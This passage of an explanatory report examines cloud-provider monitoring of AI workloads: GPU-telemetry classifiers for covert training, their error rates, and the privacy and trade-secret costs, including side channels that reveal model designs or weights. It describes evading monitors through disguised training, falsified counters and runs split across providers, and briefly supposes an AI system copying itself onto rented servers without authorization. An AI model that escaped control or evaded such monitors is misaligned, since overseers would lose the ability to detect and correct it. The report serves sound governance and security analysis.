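# Privacy, trade-secret and civil-liberties costs of monitoring customers' AI workloads

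## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's AI work

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing hardware, and workload monitoring is their observation of what customers run on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, and some smaller firms specialize in renting out AI chips. Customers may be companies, laboratories or individuals, and a workload is any job they run. Most AI workloads are either training or inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the model does well on a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' queries.

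Cloud providers have always monitored their machines to bill for them and keep them working. A newer proposal would have providers also monitor for a public purpose, such as detecting training that breaks a rule or an AI system that uses computing power without authorization. Readings detailed enough for this can also expose the design of a customer's model, the state of the customer's business, or facts about the people who use the model. How much they expose depends on which readings the provider takes, which depends on how the customer rents the hardware.

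### Four ways of renting

The largest AI models run on accelerators, which are chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data center for frontier AI holds tens of thousands of them. Few developers can afford to build one, so many rent from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can observe of its customers' work, based on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers.

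A customer who wants the most control rents bare machines ("bare metal") and installs all the software. The provider still runs the building, power supply and network, so it can measure each server's electricity use and the traffic between servers. But it has no software of its own inside the server, and Heim and colleagues rate the use of the chip's cores and memory as difficult to measure there.

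A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on part, or sometimes all, of a physical server. It runs on top of a hypervisor, a layer of software that the provider controls and that keeps customers apart. The provider can use the hypervisor to take measurements from inside the server. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can also technically read the customer's memory. Heim and colleagues write in one place that providers typically cannot inspect code and data, and in another that they will not do so without permission unless the health of the cluster or the law requires it. The second description is better, except where the customer uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that encrypts or isolates a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

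With a managed service, the provider also runs the operating system and scheduling software, and the customer supplies only a packaged program. The provider therefore knows when each job starts and stops, how many machines it uses and often how it fails. Google Cloud lists software errors and crash reports among the details it collects.

Customers of hosted models send prompts to a model that the provider runs, so both prompts and outputs pass through the provider's software. The terms for hosted models already include automatic screening. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that the automated abuse detection in Bedrock, its hosted-model service, may also apply to more than twenty other products with generative features. Heim and colleagues exclude hosted models from their proposal and address rented hardware, where the provider would have to judge a workload largely from the outside.

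### From billing records to model weights

The information a provider could use ranges from mundane to highly secret. The table below adapts the five categories of Heim and colleagues. It combines their cluster-level and server-level readings into one row, hardware telemetry, and puts traces of individual programs in a separate row.

| Layer | What it holds | Do providers have it today? |
|---|---|---|
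| Account and payment records | Names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Chip-hours and network volumes | Number and type of chips, hours of use, data entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, mostly for billing |
| Hardware telemetry | Power draw, temperature, traffic between servers, activity of each chip's cores and memory | Often, for maintenance; less on bare metal |
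| Traces of individual programs | Which small programs ran on the chip and when; counts of operations by numerical precision | Seldom for a single customer |
| Memory, code, weights and data | The model, the material it learned from, the prompts and outputs of its users | On their machines, but normally closed to them |

Telemetry means the readings that hardware and system software produce about their own operation. Content means the customer's code, weights, data, prompts and outputs. Most monitoring proposals are meant to use telemetry without inspecting content.

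A provider can use billing data to estimate how much compute a customer used. If the customer has *N* chips for *T* seconds, each chip can do at most *P* operations a second, and the customer's software achieves a fraction *u* of that peak, the compute used is *N* × *P* × *T* × *u*. Setting *u* to 1 gives a ceiling on any single job the customer could have run, and the provider doesn't have to inspect the job to calculate it. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. Their figures imply a peak of roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. That is low for an H100, so an efficient developer might need fewer chips, though very few customers rent even on that smaller scale.

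A provider cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is doing one giant training run, doing a hundred small ones, or running a busy chatbot. To tell them apart, it needs workload classification, which means inferring the type of workload from telemetry. In training, chips tend to work at a constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic, while in inference the load typically varies. Researchers have used such differences to build classifiers that were about 95% accurate on research clusters.

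Measurements of a customer's computation can reveal more than the kind of workload. A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation from which someone can infer something secret about it, and a power reading may serve as one even if nobody intends it to. Communication between servers, for example, depends on how a developer has divided a model among them, so it may reveal that division. Measurements that an engineer collects for maintenance can therefore also give a competitor clues about the customer's work.

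### Why anyone wants providers to look

Governments that regulate large models currently rely on developers' own reports. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs but specified no way of checking the reports. A cloud provider could check them because it knows how many chips a developer rented and for how long. Each provider also serves many developers, so a regulator would deal with a handful of providers instead of every firm that trains a model.

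Unauthorized use is a separate concern. An intruder with stolen credentials can run jobs on someone else's account, and an AI system that copies itself between machines, like a computer worm, would need chips to run on. Neither will report the use, and the account's owner may not know about it, so the provider may be the only party in a position to notice.

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As *securers*, they protect weights, algorithms and training data from theft. As *record keepers*, they record who used how much hardware so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As *verifiers*, they check a customer's identity and the customer's account of its work. As *enforcers*, they slow, suspend or refuse service. In the paper's example of verification, a developer says it used its chips to train several smaller models, which would escape a duty that applies to one large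 model. The provider compares this declaration with the telemetry and flags a mismatch for investigation.

Each of these roles has a counterpart in current practice. Providers already guard their buildings and networks, keep billing records and cut off customers who break the rules. AWS bans an entire kind of workload, cryptocurrency mining, in the service terms that apply to all its customers. Verification would be the largest change, because the provider would have to judge what a customer is doing and perhaps report that judgment to a government. Heim and colleagues would have providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and scrutinize only the few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model. A US rule proposed in 2024 on checking customers' identities was broader and covered all foreign customers.

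The proposal rests on the technical claim that providers can determine a workload's type and the amount of compute it used from non-confidential information, most of which they already hold. The claim about compute looks solid, given the arithmetic above. The paper says only that classifying workloads by type is "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference, and it acknowledges that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Providers cannot learn finer details, such as which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to code and data or further work on confidential computing.

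The industry currently treats these readings as "non-confidential," but Heim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that analyzing certain metadata could expose details of a customer's data. The scheme also does not work as intended when a developer owns its data centers or has close financial ties to its provider, because the party doing the checking then has an interest in the result. For those cases, Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspection and protection for whistleblowers.

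### Trade secrets, personal privacy and civil liberties

Critics of monitoring often use "privacy" as a general term for three different costs, which fall on different parties and call for different remedies.

Losing trade secrets harms the customer as a business. A model's architecture (the type of neural network, number of layers, sizes and so on) can be very valuable to a rival, and the provider may be that rival. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Google Cloud, and Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's Claude models. If Google's engineers could study the traffic between the servers Anthropic rents, they might learn how Anthropic divides a model across chips, and from that something about the model's design. This would harm Anthropic even if the traffic data included no personal information and no government ever saw it.

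Personal privacy concerns identifiable people, who may have no trade secrets. Suppose a doctoral student rents a few chips with her own credit card. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically collect government identity documents, the places and time zones from which a customer logs in, the language of her device, and web cookies describing sites she has visited. Her login records would show where she was on a given night and that she was working. Most of this exposure comes from the account layer, so a design that avoids all contact with code and weights does not reduce it.

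Monitoring puts civil liberties at risk when a state can obtain the records and use them against someone. Heim and colleagues report that Microsoft had to open between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts to the US government in 2022, under orders based on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Those orders were not specific to AI workloads, but they show the scale on which a government can obtain data from a provider. A government could make the same sort of demand for records of which organizations train models, when, and at what scale. The paper also cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a customer may have to consider more than one government.

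Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware monitoring meant for the largest models could also be used to surveil individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. The assurance that only frontier developers would face scrutiny rests on a policy threshold, which a later government could lower without changing the equipment.

### What AWS and Google promise now

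Providers' contracts already distinguish content from other data and protect content far better. In its Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It will disclose content to a government or a third party only where the law or such an order requires it, and it will notify the customer unless notice would be unlawful. The agreement defines content broadly, covering the software and data that customers or their users transfer to AWS and the computational results they derive from them. Those results would seem to include the weights of a model trained there.

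A record of a server's power draw does not fit that definition of content, because AWS's equipment produces it and the customer never transferred it, so other promises apply. In its Service Terms, updated on 11 May 2026, AWS says it will not use "Individualized Usage Data", meaning data about the use of its services that is specifically identified with a customer's account, to compete with that customer's products. This addresses part of the worry about trade secrets. However, AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, and the clause restricting disclosure to governments covers only content. Labels and resource names do not count as content either. If a hospital names a machine after a patient, the stronger promise about content does not cover that name. AWS advises customers to keep sensitive information out of such fields.

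The same documents give AWS some of the powers that a verifier or enforcer would want. Customers must supply information related to their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check compliance with the agreement. AWS may suspend service as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to any third party. It may also change the agreement by posting a new version on its website, so customers cannot rely on today's terms to limit monitoring in the future.

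Google Cloud distinguishes "Customer Data", which the customer or its users provide for processing, from "Service Data". In its privacy notice, it lists usage, operational status and performance metrics among the Service Data it collects. It uses this data to run and improve its products and to detect abuse and illegal activity. It keeps most types for up to 180 days, but it can keep data needed for security or abuse investigations for more than a year, and it typically keeps payment records for at least five years.

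Google Cloud says it does not sell Service Data, but it reserves the right to share the data outside the company when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to meet an enforceable government request, to enforce its agreements, or to protect the public from harm as the law requires or permits. The last ground would apparently let Google pass on usage records about a suspicious workload without waiting for an order.

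The definition of Service Data leaves another gap. Google Cloud's notice for acquired products defines it as personal information that Google Cloud collects or generates while providing and administering a service, excluding Customer Data. Power readings from a company's cluster may not relate to any person, and the company did not provide them for processing, so under that wording they are neither Service Data nor Customer Data. Workload classification would rely on these readings. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would have to write detailed rules into their terms of service on how they collect, store and use them.

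## Which signals detect AI training, and how well

Before a provider monitors workloads for a public purpose, someone has to decide what to find out, such as whether a job is training, how large it is, whether anyone authorized it, or whether it could cause harm. These questions need different evidence. Research on workload classification mostly addresses whether a job is training, because rules on large models usually apply to training and because training leaves a physical trace that inference does not.

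### Why training leaves a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chip runs a forward pass, multiplying numbers by the model's weights layer by layer until it reaches an output. This takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Inference consists only of forward passes.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. For each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which come from the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six in total, three times as many as inference.

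After one or more forward and backward passes, the chip updates the model's weights. This optimizer update requires little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a GPU and found that the update was the clearest sign of training.

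*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer cannot avoid the extra computation that training requires, namely the backward pass and the weight update. The developer can spread this computation over time or train less, but a job that skips it is no longer training. The physics is sound, but it helps a provider less than it might seem to, because the provider does not see how many tokens a chip has processed and so cannot calculate the energy used per token. The provider sees only that the chip is busy, and inference can keep a chip just as busy as training does.

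Rahman and Tajdari tested a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They calculated it for 286 configurations of work that was not training, and 101 (35%) fell inside the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt looked especially similar to training because the chip processes many tokens at once in both. A single value of arithmetic intensity is therefore a poor guide to whether a workload is training, and a classifier needs patterns over time.

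### From readings to a verdict

A provider that reads nine counters on a GPU once a second collects 270 numbers in 30 seconds. It cannot usefully compare them one by one with a recording of known training, because two jobs rarely start at the same moment or run at the same speed. Software therefore reduces each stretch of readings, or window, to a set of features, such as the average power draw or how much memory use varied.

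Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features per window. Of these, 117 come from computing thirteen ordinary statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of the nine counters. Another fifteen measure autocorrelation, which is how closely the chip's activity, power draw or memory use resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the rate at which memory fills up, the share of time the chip sits idle, and any regular rhythm in the power draw. A provider that reads the counters once a second can't properly resolve a rhythm that repeats more often than every two seconds, so it can't tell short training steps apart.

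Rahman and Tajdari train the classifier on windows whose workload they already know. It is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Combining the trees' outputs gives a probability that the window contains training. For practical use, the researchers run two forests in sequence. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed so that it depends less on the particular chip or model.

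A detector that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which a workload is flagged as training. With a lower threshold, the provider catches more training but also wrongly flags more other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low threshold, whereas a provider would prefer a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A contract or regulation that requires "98% accuracy" without fixing the threshold leaves this choice to whoever runs the system.

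The provider also needs a rule for when repeated flags should trigger an alarm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a rule that raises an alarm only when a detector flags three of five consecutive windows. If a classifier wrongly flagged 3% of windows independently, that rule would reduce false alarms to about one in 4,000 groups of five. Real errors are not independent, because an unusual but innocent program may look like training in every window, and checking more windows would then repeat the same mistake.

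### Nine counters on nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters come from NVML, Nvidia's management library for its GPUs. They measure how much of the time the chip's cores and memory are active, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. Reading them did not measurably slow the monitored work. To check the power counter, the researchers connected one desktop computer to a smart plug. Under ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the counter reported.

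The researchers did 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other cases, including scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

With 30-second windows, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At a large provider, that error rate could affect many innocent customers. No run supplied data for both building and testing the classifier. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows, so a provider would gain little accuracy by waiting longer.

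These figures cover the whole collection, including disguised runs, and the classifier had usually learned from similar disguises. It detected about 92% of training on average under disguises it had not learned from, but only about 43% under the hardest kind.

Rahman and Tajdari also left out each GPU model in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight, and tested it on the missing one. It scored 100% on every model except the B200, for which their text gives 99.4% and their table 99.8%. These scores are higher than the 98.2% for the whole collection, even though the test seems harder. A likely reason is that many of the same programs had also run on the other GPUs, so they were already in the training data. An early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads withheld from its training one at a time. A provider also needs examples from several kinds of hardware, because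 classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs.

The result is promising, but designers should rely on it cautiously. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, where workshop papers usually receive lighter review than those in the main program. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates limits on AI training and has an interest in showing that governments could enforce them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Rahman's colleague Cankaya, describes monitoring for an "arms-control-like" agreement between rival states. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads, which makes their findings easier to check.

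The experiments also differ from a commercial cloud. No run used more than one server or eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters (weights). The researchers acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once or ordinary data processing, both of which are common in real data centers. The training runs they list include supervised training and fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating outputs to learn from. The chip is doing inference during that time, so a classifier may have more trouble recognizing reinforcement learning as training.

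Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can falsify the counters. In their cloud scenario, as in a managed service, the customer controls only application software, while the provider controls the operating system and everything beneath it. A customer on bare metal could make the operating system return false values. The same may be true of a customer whose virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, because the driver that reads the counters then runs inside that virtual machine. Where the customer has that much control, the provider would need chips that protect and sign their own readings.

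### Probes, profilers, puzzles and memory scans

A provider that doesn't trust the counters can measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not learned from. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256.

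This result supports Rahman and Tajdari's, because the same distinction appeared with a different instrument. Kimpson recorded 300 new traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. The classifier scored 0.933 on them, compared with 0.955 in the original study, on a scale where 1 is perfect and all three kinds of work count equally. The scores agree reasonably well, though both teams used an H200 hosted by the same company.

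A regulator would need access to the data center to install such probes, but a cloud provider owns the building and the cables, so it could use the probes even on bare-metal servers. It would have to install and maintain a sensor for every GPU it wanted to monitor. Researchers have used similar measurements to recover the design of a model.

Other researchers measure the small programs, called kernels, that make up a GPU job. The chip can count each kernel's operations and memory accesses. WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues (2026), collects 24 such counts with Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for diagnosing slow programs. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A provider could perhaps tolerate this for a short spot check, but it could not keep the tool running on work that customers pay for by the hour.

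Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the tests in sept-usc's *Wave*, the code published with the WAVE paper, concern the size of a model that is already running. The amount of multiplication depends on the number and width of the model's layers, so the counts can show that a claim about its size is false. In the main tests, the claimed limit is 25% above or below the true size. This could help a customer check that a service is running the large model it advertises, but the same counts reveal facts about the model's design.

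The slowdown comes largely from the tool. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar et al., 2025) proposes small monitoring units inside the GPU that would read performance counters while the main computation continues, and finds that they would barely slow the chip. The units are designed to detect tampering with a computation, and a chipmaker would have to build them into new hardware. If one did, slowdown would no longer be a reason to avoid program-level counters, but the counters would still expose customers' designs.

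*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case of an outsider who trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The outsider sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. Some puzzles require a long search or a large matrix multiplication, and the answer comes late if the chip is busy with other work. In one test on an older Nvidia GPU, the T4, a language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers somewhat, and one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them more.

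Another test fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requires a calculation that uses all of that data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model has to fetch it back over a slower link, which causes a detectable delay. This method uses little power between checks, whereas the continuous puzzles use a lot and compete with the customer's own work for the chip.

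Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as "heuristic indicators" of use. They can suggest that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but they do not distinguish training from inference. A cloud provider would gain little from them, since it owns the server and can measure the server's electricity use directly. They are better suited to a regulator or chipmaker that has reason to distrust the provider.

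Google already uses a far more intrusive method, reading the memory of customers' virtual machines to find cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software. According to Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview*, the hypervisor scans each machine soon after it is created and then every 30 minutes, without pausing it. The service compares parts of the memory with known mining software and searches for patterns typical of miners, such as constants used in their calculations. It also checks the names of running applications and how much processor time each uses.

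Google left this scanning off by default when it introduced the service, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. It now turns the scanning on automatically for organizations enrolled in the Premium tier of Security Command Center, its security product, but they can turn it off. Customers see the findings in their own accounts. The examples in Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* include the name of the suspicious program, where it is stored and the command that started it.

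Google developed VM Threat Detection because intruders often break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Google Cloud's announcement, *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, cites a report in which 86% of compromised cloud instances had been used for mining. Victims of these break-ins have good reason to want the scan, but a customer under suspicion would have a motive to switch it off. Google also cannot scan machines that use its confidential-computing option.

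Memory scanning would also detect AI training less well than it detects cryptocurrency mining. Much mining software is publicly available and recognizable, and few businesses have a legitimate reason to run it on a rented server. AI developers use the same software libraries for training and inference, and for permitted and forbidden work. A provider that found one of these libraries in a customer's memory would learn very little, and would have to examine the customer's own code and data to learn more.

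| Signal | What the provider has to read | What it can help to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPU counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Telemetry, once a second | Whether a job is training | The customer may control the counters |
| Current in the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Telemetry, up to millions of times a second | Whether a job is training | A probe on every GPU |
| Program-level counters (WAVE) | Counts for each small program | The size of a running model | Very slow with current tools |
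| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | Answers and response times | Whether a GPU is in use | Uses the customer's chip; does not identify training |
| Memory scanning (Google Cloud) | Content | Whether known mining software is present | Intrusive; fails on confidential machines |

### Size, permission and harm

Once a provider has identified training, it can estimate how much computation was used by combining the classifier's output with billing records. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 GPUs for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the classifier labels 40% of the time windows as training. At full speed, the chips could have done about 10²⁵ operations in those windows. Real software might achieve 30% to 50% of full speed, which gives 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the revoked US reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Uncertainty about the software's efficiency affects this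 estimate much more than a classifier error of a few percent would.

The estimate still combines all the customer's training runs. Traffic between servers could help separate them, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test across servers. A developer could also divide a run among several providers so that none sees the total. To measure the total, someone would then have to combine all the providers' records, which would expose each customer's business to more people.

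It is harder to determine whether anyone authorized the work. Kimpson's experiment comes closest to testing this. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it did the work its operator had declared (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). The detector then flagged anything that looked different, without having been taught what training looks like. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held across 1,000 GPUs, the provider would receive more than 100 false alarms an hour.

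The method depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recording that taught the detector what was normal, the detector flagged every window of prompt-reading, although the operator had declared that work. A cloud customer who updated its software or changed its model might be flagged in the same way without doing anything wrong. Missing real training is a worse failure. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in one of the hidden runs and gave no sign of a problem. All the AI workloads in this experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters.

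Even a perfect detector of AI training could show only whether a job matches what the customer declared. That is useful if a company rents GPUs to run a chatbot and someone starts training on them overnight. But if an intruder steals the credentials of a laboratory that trains models every day, the intruder's training runs will look much like the laboratory's own. An AI system that copied itself to rented servers would mostly be running inference, so a training detector would usually miss it. To detect such cases, the provider needs to know who started the job and whether that person or system had permission. Login records and the customer's list of approved jobs are more likely to show that than power draw.

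A provider can learn almost nothing about harm from telemetry. Two laboratories might fine-tune the same model on equally large sets of biological data, one to design vaccines and the other to design toxins. The chips would perform the same operations in the same order, and their counters would look the same. Rahman and Tajdari say their nine counters protect privacy because the counters do not reveal a customer's data. For the same reason, a provider cannot use them to tell what a model is for. It would have to look at the content, rely on what the customer says, or investigate by other means.

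## What the same signals reveal about a customer's model

Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as "content-agnostic". Their classifier does not read a customer's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers). The description is correct about access, but it is too strong about what someone could infer from the readings, which also matters to a customer with trade secrets. Researchers have used power, temperature and traffic readings to identify which of several known models was running. On clusters of about a thousand chips, they have also reconstructed how developers divided their training runs. Nobody has yet shown that such readings are enough to recover the design of an unknown frontier model.

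### How a model's design affects the readings

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. The mechanism has several parallel heads, which can pick up different relations. The developer chooses the number of layers and heads and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token. For each run, the developer chooses a batch size, which is how much text the chips process together.

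Memory use gives the most direct evidence of a model's size. At a common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Training also requires memory for the calculated changes to the weights and for the optimizer's records. A typical setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for the same model, plus memory for intermediate results, which grows with batch size. An observer can use this arithmetic to put an upper limit on a model's size, but the limit may be loose because many inference programs reserve most of a chip's memory at the start, whatever the model needs.

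A chip uses more power when it has more calculations to do at once. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, shows that larger models, larger batches and longer texts generally raise power during fine-tuning. The increase shrinks as the chip approaches its power limit, and beyond that point extra work mostly makes the job take longer. Frontier developers try to keep their chips busy, so average power draw may be a poor indicator of model size, and the time each training step takes may be a better one.

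During inference, a GPU draws a lot of power while reading prompts, less while generating text, and least while idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds that the power drawn in each state depends on the model and on how many GPUs share its layers. The paper uses this pattern to predict electricity demand, with a median energy error below 5% for most configurations. An observer would have to work backward from power to configuration, which is harder because two different configurations may draw similar power. Temperature follows power with a delay, so it smooths out brief changes but still reflects the overall load.

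Traffic between chips depends on how the developer divides the work. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and combine their results at the end of each step. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results along. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer, and the chips involved exchange so much data that developers usually keep them inside one server. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), each strategy requires its own set of communication operations. An observer can therefore look for signs of the strategy in the size and timing of messages, without reading their contents.

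*FLINT* (2026) applies the same principle to a 5G network in which separate devices train copies of a model and send updates to a server. The observer reads only the network's scheduling messages, which give the size, direction and time of each transmission. Some families of models send similar amounts of data, but the observer can still tell them apart by the timing of their transmissions. Data-center networks work very differently, so this result supports the principle but is little evidence that the same method would work there.

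### Identifying a model from power and heat

Research on these leaks predates the proposals to use telemetry for AI governance. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes Leaky DNN, an attack that recovered details of a model's architecture from delays when a shared GPU switched between jobs. Rahman and Tajdari themselves cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues inferred a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

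In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) asked what one cloud customer could learn about another's model when both use the same GPU. Nvidia's partitioning technology gives each customer separate memory and computing cores, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, so their readings include the effects of other customers' work. A customer can read the sensors with a standard tool and ordinary user rights.

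The researchers ran models on an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU, and read its power and temperature about seven times a second. They recorded 100 traces of 120 seconds for each model, trained a small neural network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. For eight public language models from four families, the network identified the correct family 89% of the time on average. Half of these models were from one family, T5, so always guessing T5 would have been right about 50% of the time. For eight vision models, also from four families, average accuracy was about 85%.

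Within a model family, the classifier identified the number of attention heads or layers with 100% accuracy. For heads, it could have done this by recognizing a model's overall size, even if the number of heads itself had no effect on the signals. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, but they also differ greatly in size. In each vision family tested this way, the models with more heads were also wider. On nine transformers that the researchers built themselves, accuracy on heads and layers ranged from 96% to 100%.

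Other jobs on the GPU made identification somewhat harder. When the researchers ran matrix multiplications at the same time, accuracy in identifying a language model's family stayed at about 89%. Accuracy fell to 92% for the number of layers in Meta's models and to 87% for the number of attention heads in T5. They report only a small further drop with three or four jobs running at once.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then used what they had learned to build a substitute for a public translation model, with the same numbers of layers and heads. Its outputs closely matched the original's. The match hardly changed when they varied the width of one component, so a copier may not need the exact design. They also used substitute vision models to prepare misleading images, which fooled the originals about 93% of the time. Knowing the approximate design might therefore help an attacker, though the paper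 does not show how much worse a substitute based on a wrong guess would have done.

The experiment is far from stealing a frontier model's design. The classifier chose from a short list of public models it had already seen, each running inference on one GPU. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, which would not happen in a busy data center. All the public language models had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, whereas most chatbots now use only a decoder. A provider would have better access than the attacker in this study, because it could read more counters and would know which jobs shared a chip. But it would still have no labeled recordings of a secret design to compare with those from a customer's workload.

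The researchers reported the leak to Nvidia, which offered to acknowledge them on its product-security page and approved publication. Nvidia said that telemetry should be turned off in more security-sensitive settings, such as confidential computing and partitioned GPUs, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Nvidia thus accepts that power and temperature readings can be sensitive. Turning telemetry off would protect customers from one another, but if the provider also lost access, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would not have the signals it needs.

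### The counters that detect training can also identify models

An older study, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), comes closer to the monitoring that governance proposals describe. Tang, Chen and colleagues wanted to help operators understand the jobs on a research cluster and use its hardware efficiently. They collected readings from 3,430 training jobs, some of which used several GPUs, and tested whether a classifier could identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was training. Some designs were versions of the same network with different numbers of layers.

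The classifier used seven GPU readings. Five of them, including power draw and memory use, are also among Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters. Tang and colleagues reduced a minute of readings to 28 numbers that describe how much each reading varied and how closely it moved with the others. Their classifier, a random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's, identified the design with 93% accuracy from a minute in the middle of the job. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Accuracy was 82% for the first minute, perhaps because many programs load and prepare data in similar ways.

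All the labeled jobs in this study were machine learning, and the classifier distinguished between neural networks. The study is therefore better evidence that telemetry leaks hyperparameters than that it can distinguish machine learning from other computing, which is what Rahman and Tajdari cite it for.

The 93% figure needs some caution. Tang and colleagues used 80% of their GPU recordings for training and 20% for testing. If recordings from the same multi-GPU job were in both sets, the test was too easy. They also took about nine readings a second, compared with Rahman and Tajdari's one. Slower readings might preserve much of the information, since the 28 numbers do not depend on the order of the readings, but Tang and colleagues did not test this. The networks were small by current standards, and all 26 designs were known in advance.

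Stealing weights requires much finer measurements. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. *Kraken* (2026) also infers weights from such emissions, using a more detailed model of how a GPU runs threads in groups of 32. A counter that reports once a second cannot distinguish the individual operations that these attacks exploit. Designers who prefer external probes should be more careful. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes millions of samples a second, and they note that most published work on physical side channels describes attacks.

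### Traffic between GPUs in one server

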